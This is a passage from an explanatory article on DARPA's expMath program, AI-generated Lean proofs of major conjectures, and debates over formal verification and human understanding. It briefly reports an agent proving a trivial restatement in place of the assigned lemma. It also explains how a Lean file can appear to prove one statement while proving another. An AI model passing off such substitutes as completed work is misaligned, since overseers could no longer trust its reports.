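Each term on the right covers one size of square. For side $s$, the numerator $X^{s^2}$ accounts for the square and the denominator for the two leftover pieces. A mathematician can accept this from the picture, but Lean's library didn't include a formal version of it. The mathematician outlined the argument in a few chat messages, and Lea worked out the details with 38 calls to subordinate agents. Most of the mathematician's 28 messages just approved a definition or approach that Lea had proposed. Only one corrected a serious mistake. Near the end, an agent had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the lemma it was supposed to prove.

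This is good evidence that Lea can fill in a human plan, though Patel and colleagues don't compare Lea with other systems. It provides little evidence about decomposition, because a person supplied the central idea and the result was already known. Lea used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its language model, so the team's own contribution was the workspace around it. Their design also reflects some doubt about automating decomposition at all. In a survey they cite, 66.7% of students and researchers wanted to keep strategic control of a formalization and delegate the mechanical work.

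Eduardo Teixeira, a mathematician on the NYU-led team, has also published new mathematics with collaborators under the award. For *Symmetric Kahane–Salem–Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026), they used Lea to check several proofs and compare alternative formulations. For *Hardy–Littlewood Constants Beyond Polarization* (2026), they used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to stress-test ideas. The mathematicians directed the work and AI assisted, which is roughly the collaboration DARPA asked for, but neither paper reports how much time the AI saved.

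### The Millennium problems arrive early

When DARPA was looking for bidders, AI seemed a long way from research mathematics. In April 2025, Shafto was presenting a slide that showed OpenAI's o1, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, failing at basic mathematics. According to DARPA's synopsis of the competition, which survives in HigherGov's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), automatic formalization had not reached the level of graduate textbook problems.

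By February 2026 Shafto expected much faster progress. In slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto divided AI mathematics into "ages" and labeled the current one the "First proof age", after a set of research lemmas that mathematicians had just released as a challenge to AI. The next two were the "Fields medal age" and the "Millennium prize age", apparently with guesses of "2026?" and "2027-2028?" respectively.

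Even that was slightly too cautious. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) puts the time at 88 hours. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines.

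That proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid, so Liu (2026) doesn't count it as a solution to the Millennium problem in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents it as the solution. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Clay's official description permits a suitably smooth force in a proof of breakdown. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of NYU and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof for a fluid with no outside force. They made heavy use of AI to produce it and included about 600,000 lines of Lean.

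On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran the entire proof through Lean's own checker and the part the theorems depend on through an independently written one, and found no errors. Shafto's guess was much closer than that of forecasters, who a week earlier had still expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

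OpenAI ran a huge number of agents in parallel for a few days, while Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Alpöge had the starting idea, a combination of two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude towards the real problem. Claude then took over much of the invention.

There is no sign that any expMath team took part in these proofs. Buckmaster's university, NYU, has a team, but Buckmaster isn't among its announced members and didn't co-write the Lea paper. So within nine months of the teams' start, companies outside the program had solved two of the three problems DARPA had attached to its test fields. The third, P versus NP, is not in Liu's chronology of major AI results.

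### Overtaken, or still waiting for abstraction?

General-purpose models may have overtaken the program. DARPA argued in 2025 that real progress would need methods "beyond statistical approaches in current language models". Commercial language models, given a proof checker and enough agents or expert guidance, then did far more than the program's targets required. The same systems could very likely fill in a missing lemma in a graduate textbook, though no published score confirms this. The NYU team's reliance on GPT-5.5 suggests that academic groups will mostly build on these models rather than compete with them.

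Building on them can still be worthwhile. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra, even with expert guidance, failed to find a new algebraic proof of a known result called the Hartshorne conjecture. Pharos, a system that organizes several agents like a research group, found one in 20 hours using the same model. Liu's group built Pharos and chose the example, so it may not be typical, but it suggests that dividing up a problem better can help even with a very strong model.

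On the other reading, the program's central aim remains unmet. Shafto's February slides described AI's results up to then as largely "hammer and chisel" efforts. The phrase alludes to the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who compared a hard problem to a nut that you can either crack with a hammer and chisel or surround with general theory, like a rising sea, until it opens easily. Only building the theory produces much that other people can use.

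The Riemann proof shows that success at proving can far outpace success at abstraction. On the four steps of DARPA's own test, Claude and Alpöge had to propose a vast number of lemmas, and they formalized and proved them all but have not yet explained them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's reader's guide, a 265-page working draft, covers only the simplest case of the theorem and relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright.

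But an unreadable proof can still contain good abstractions. Alpöge's method also settles the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions, so at least some of its ideas aren't specific to one problem. A shortened version of the proof followed within five days. A clearer example came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane by bringing in algebraic number theory. Nine mathematicians soon checked and explained the argument, and Liu reports that many mathematicians thought the method novel enough for a top journal.

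The evidence therefore favours the first reading for proving and formalizing, but leaves the question of abstraction open. One could settle it directly by counting how often mathematicians or other AI systems use an AI's lemmas to prove something unrelated. Lean makes this fairly easy because it can list everything a proof depends on. But expMath's published targets cover only whether a system can fill the gap in a paper and how quickly, so a lemma that nobody uses again would score as well as a widely used one.

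## Checked proofs and human understanding: Shafto's public case for verification

Shafto wants machine-checked proofs to spread well beyond mathematics. In an August 2026 essay for TIME, *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, Shafto, Ken Ono and Scott Duke Kominers called for mathematical verification to become a national mission. Kominers is an economist at Harvard. Ono is a number theorist on leave from the University of Virginia to work as founding mathematician at Axiom Math, a startup whose tools translate proofs into Lean and check them.

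Ono has a financial interest in the idea. He draws a salary from Axiom and owns shares in it, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), which put the company's valuation at $1.6 billion. The *Q&A* also says tools like Axiom's could one day check AI-written code, a potentially lucrative service. Axiom gave one of the company talks at expMath's kickoff.

### Why Shafto wants public money for proofs

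Shafto's *The Infinity Project* (2025) proposed that the US government fund a $112.5 million contest among mathematics institutes to formalize all of mathematics within five years. It argues that mathematics is valuable, having given rise to computing and cryptography, but that few people can use it fully because writing a valid proof takes years of training. About 2,000 mathematicians finish a PhD each year, compared with some 21,000 new medical doctors.

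Even experts struggle to trust each other's proofs. In The Economist's *Strength in numbers* (2026), Shafto called trust the "core bottleneck in mathematics". The article gives the example of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the densest way to stack spheres, which mathematicians took more than a decade to accept. A Lean proof would shorten that wait, but translating an argument into Lean is slow, expert work. Shafto expects AI to take over this work, because AI is already good at translation and programming, and Lean's checker will reject any steps the AI makes up.

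Shafto then moves from mathematics to security. Americans suffer more than 3,200 data breaches a year, at an average cost of $4.9 million, or about $16 billion in total. Many exploit software flaws that a proof could have ruled out. Engineers already verify some software with proofs, but case by case, and Shafto thinks better mathematics would let them prove general results automatically. At that cost, preventing even 1% of breaches would repay the project within a year.

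This is the weakest step in the argument. The project would produce theorems, tools and a few demonstrations, but companies would still have to write specifications for their own software and prove that it meets them. Attackers also get in with stolen passwords, which a proof about the code doesn't prevent.

Shafto argues that industry won't do the job because mathematics has no direct value to a company and because only institutions that mathematicians trust could organize so many of them. The claim about value now looks weak, since investors have put large sums into Axiom and its competitors. By April 2026, a system from one competitor, Math Inc., had formalized Maryna Viazovska's proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions within weeks.

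The claim about trust has held up better. Shafto told The Economist that mathematical knowledge is "a hot mess of papers, text books and human heads", and later joined Viazovska and Terence Tao on its podcast, *Maths enters its AI era*, to discuss using AI to organize the literature into a common language. A company can profit from proving a famous theorem, but it has less reason to maintain definitions for everyone else. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), the work of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, recommends that subject experts guide how shared formal libraries are built and maintained.

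### Four obstacles to automatic formalization

In the February 2026 talk at the Topos Institute, Shafto listed four problems that AI would have to solve before it could formalize mathematics on a large scale without much human effort.

A formal statement may not mean the same thing as the informal one it resembles. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another must give a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. As a result, the familiar rule $a-b+b=a$ can fail. With $a=2$ and $b=3$, the left side is $0+3=3$. The rule holds only if $b\le a$, or if the author uses integers instead.

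Here Lean would refuse to prove the rule, which at least alerts the author. It is worse when the convention makes a statement too easy to prove. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets an account go below zero, and someone writes:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    balance - withdrawal ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this immediately, because every natural number is at least 0. The theorem would hold even if the bank let customers with $2 withdraw $3. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes a similar case in research. Midway through a project, a team discovered that Lean had accepted a theorem other than the one they meant. A function returned "junk" values outside its proper range, which changed the statement's meaning but left every proof valid.

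Shafto suggests checking a formal statement by deriving its consequences and comparing them with those that mathematicians state in prose. This would work on the bank's theorem, because its arithmetic implies that withdrawing $3 from $2 leaves $0. The check is harder for minor lemmas, which may have no counterpart in the paper. A system would first have to translate them back into prose, and a translator that mistranslated "minus" in one direction could easily make the same mistake in the other.

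**Can AI fill in what papers leave out?** Authors skip steps they expect readers to supply. In one of Shafto's examples, one theorem needed 39 definitions and lemmas, but the whole paper contained only 19. Shafto proposed training AI on a curriculum that removes progressively more of an argument, similar to expMath's missing-lemma test. AI companies have made the most progress on this problem, as the very large Lean proofs of autumn 2026 show.

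**Does the proof prove the claim?** *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that users can invent their own notation and run almost any code while Lean translates a file into a proof. This flexibility is convenient for mathematicians, but it also lets a file look like a proof of one thing and contain a proof of another. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If the axiom is false, anything follows from it. Reviewers can guard against this by listing the axioms a theorem depends on and running the finished proof through a separate checker, as Rubinstein did for the Riemann hypothesis.

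A formal proof can be hard to read because it includes all the details that human authors would have left out as obvious. Turning it back into useful prose means deciding which of those details matter, and Lean's checker doesn't help with that.

### What a checked proof covers

Suppose someone asks an AI model to put ten names in alphabetical order. A checker can confirm that the list is in order and contains the same ten names, which proves that one answer correct. If the model instead writes a program that sorts names, a proof can show that the program works for every list. Neither proof shows how likely the model is to get its next task right. That would take a guarantee about the model itself, which AIQ aims to find.

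Even a long record of checked proofs doesn't amount to such a guarantee. A program that types random characters and sends them to Lean will eventually produce a valid proof if it runs for long enough, and that proof will be as certain as any mathematician's. The program is still useless, because nearly all of its attempts fail. Lean checks a proof the same way however it was produced, so a successful check isn't evidence that the source is reliable unless someone also counts the failures.

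Collas raises this issue about ten long-open problems that OpenAI reported solving in August 2026, for roughly $2,000 each. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs but didn't say how many problems the system had tried. That number doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it does affect the estimated success rate. If the system tried ten randomly chosen problems and solved them all, its success rate on similar problems is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. If it tried a thousand, the rate is around 1%.

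First Proof, the mathematicians' challenge to AI, does report the number of attempts. Collas says that AI solved seven of its ten problems at publication quality, under controlled conditions. Ten problems are still too few to establish much, because a single system that solved seven out of ten randomly chosen problems could have a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

If a company releases only proofs that a sound checker accepts, users will never receive an invalid proof, even if the model is unreliable. They may, however, receive no proof at all. This is a valuable guarantee about the model and checker together, but it covers only the finished proof. It doesn't limit what an AI agent does while producing the proof, such as deleting someone's files.

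### Saying what the program should do

Verifying software depends on the specification, the formal statement of what a program should do. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). An AI rewrites an encryption library, and the new code passes every test. But one of its steps depends on the secret key, so an attacker can learn about the key by timing the program.

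A simpler program shows how much timing can reveal. Suppose the program compares a guess with a secret 16-byte code, one byte at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. The longer it runs, the more bytes matched. Each byte has 256 possible values, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses to find the code. Without timing, the attacker could need up to $256^{16}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$.

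De Moura argues that a proof about timing would catch such a leak where tests and human reviewers miss it. But a proof that the program accepts only the correct code would succeed despite the leak, so someone has to think of timing when writing the specification.

One reply is that incomplete specifications are still useful. A supporter of verified code, commenting on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, notes that a program can come with a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. Engineers can state that requirement in a line and keep it through every rewrite of the code. But the same commenter called the more ambitious proposals for proving AI systems safe "wildly unrealistic".

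Another reply is that proofs can now be produced quickly enough for people to spend their time on specifications instead. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude, while a comparable one had taken several months by hand. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about having people write the specification and AI write both the program and the proof, reported success rates of 27% in Lean and 44% in Rust. Those results predate the current models, which would very likely do better. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the specifications.

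*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes between a program that doesn't meet its specification and a specification that doesn't fit the world. A proof can rule out only the first problem. Shafto's example in *The Infinity Project* is the Western blot, a laboratory method for identifying proteins that doctors have used to confirm HIV tests. Machines now automate much of it, and hackers could attack them. Engineers could prove that each machine follows its instructions. They could then combine the proofs to cover the whole process, including failures that arise only when machines interact, but they couldn't prove that a technician had loaded the right patient's sample.

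Many tasks have no obvious formal statement. In the Topos talk, Shafto considered extending formalization to three other fields. In programming, ordinary mathematical prose could become a programming language, with people describing the result they want and the machine working out the steps. Quantum computing is also a good fit, since its theory is already mathematical. Shafto has spent much of a career in behavioural science, which is a poor fit because it is "not totally clear what to formalize, given the limited state of theory", as Shafto put it, but still thought the potential gain was largest there.

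The one candidate Shafto named was preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. Without a plan, a researcher can keep trying analyses until one looks significant. With 20 independent analyses and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Preregistration should prevent this, but few people check whether researchers kept to their plans. Shafto suggested that AI could translate the plan into analysis code and formal verification could then confirm that the researchers ran the analysis they had promised.

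This would be worthwhile, but it would verify only the procedure. In the squeaking toy experiment, for example, it could confirm that Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues made the comparisons they had planned, but not that a child's playing time is a good measure of curiosity or that the explanation in terms of teaching is right.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians spent much of autumn 2026 arguing over a different worry, that people may learn nothing from a correct proof of the right statement. Tao (2026) argues in *Math 2.0* that when proofs of hard theorems were rare, solving open problems was a reasonable proxy for what mathematicians really wanted, such as insight and new concepts. Now that AI has made proofs abundant, Tao thinks the proxy is no longer a good guide to those goals, and that pursuing it blindly does harm. Tao's proposed "Math 2.0" would use AI to support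 the mathematical community and the understanding that mathematics brings to its applications.

In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao complains that AI-written proofs spend pages on routine steps, hide the new idea in one subsection, and often fail to cite the work they draw on. He also says that nobody becomes a better mathematician by producing them. He accepts that better prompting could fix some of this, but says that many people stop once they have a solution, perhaps one checked in Lean. Tao works on one of the expMath teams and has long supported Lean, so he isn't objecting to formal proof itself.

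Incentives are part of the problem. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities reward a new and compelling "motivated explanation" as they have rewarded the proof of an open problem. Grant Sanderson makes popular mathematics videos, so he is arguing for the kind of work he does, but the proposal would also give people a reason to explain the thousands of pages that AI now produces.

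At an MIT panel on 16 November, Tristan Buckmaster said that "for math to be important, it has to have human understanding" (Chu, 2026, *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future*). Four days later, he and Levent Alpöge posted their AI-assisted Navier–Stokes proof. The two are consistent because understanding can come after a proof, though it takes much longer. Collas observes that refereeing has always both caught errors and helped other mathematicians absorb results. Lean can catch errors as fast as machines write proofs, but it doesn't help mathematicians absorb the results.

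Shafto largely agrees with the critics about the goal. *The Infinity Project* says that AI-generated mathematics must introduce useful concepts as well as be true, and readable prose is one of the four problems in the Topos talk. Any disagreement is over how much checking achieves by itself. For software it achieves a lot, because people who send a message through a verified encryption library are safer even if nobody can follow the proof. In pure mathematics, a theorem that nobody understands has much less value, because its main use is to help people think about the next theorem.

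Even for software, though, verification doesn't solve the problem in the TIME essay's title. The code would be more reliable, but still no one would understand it. When the requirements change, someone still has to know enough to write the new specification.

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, wants to use mathematics to understand AI itself. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he hopes to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluating AI systems and understanding their decisions. In September he co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can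 Help*, Tsimerman (2026) argues that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundations precisely and rigorously.

This is closer to AIQ than to expMath, but it could have the same problem as pure mathematics. If an AI proved in a million lines of Lean that a certain model would never reveal a password, engineers could rely on the result as far as its assumptions held. But they would learn little about how to build the next model unless someone could explain why the result was true.
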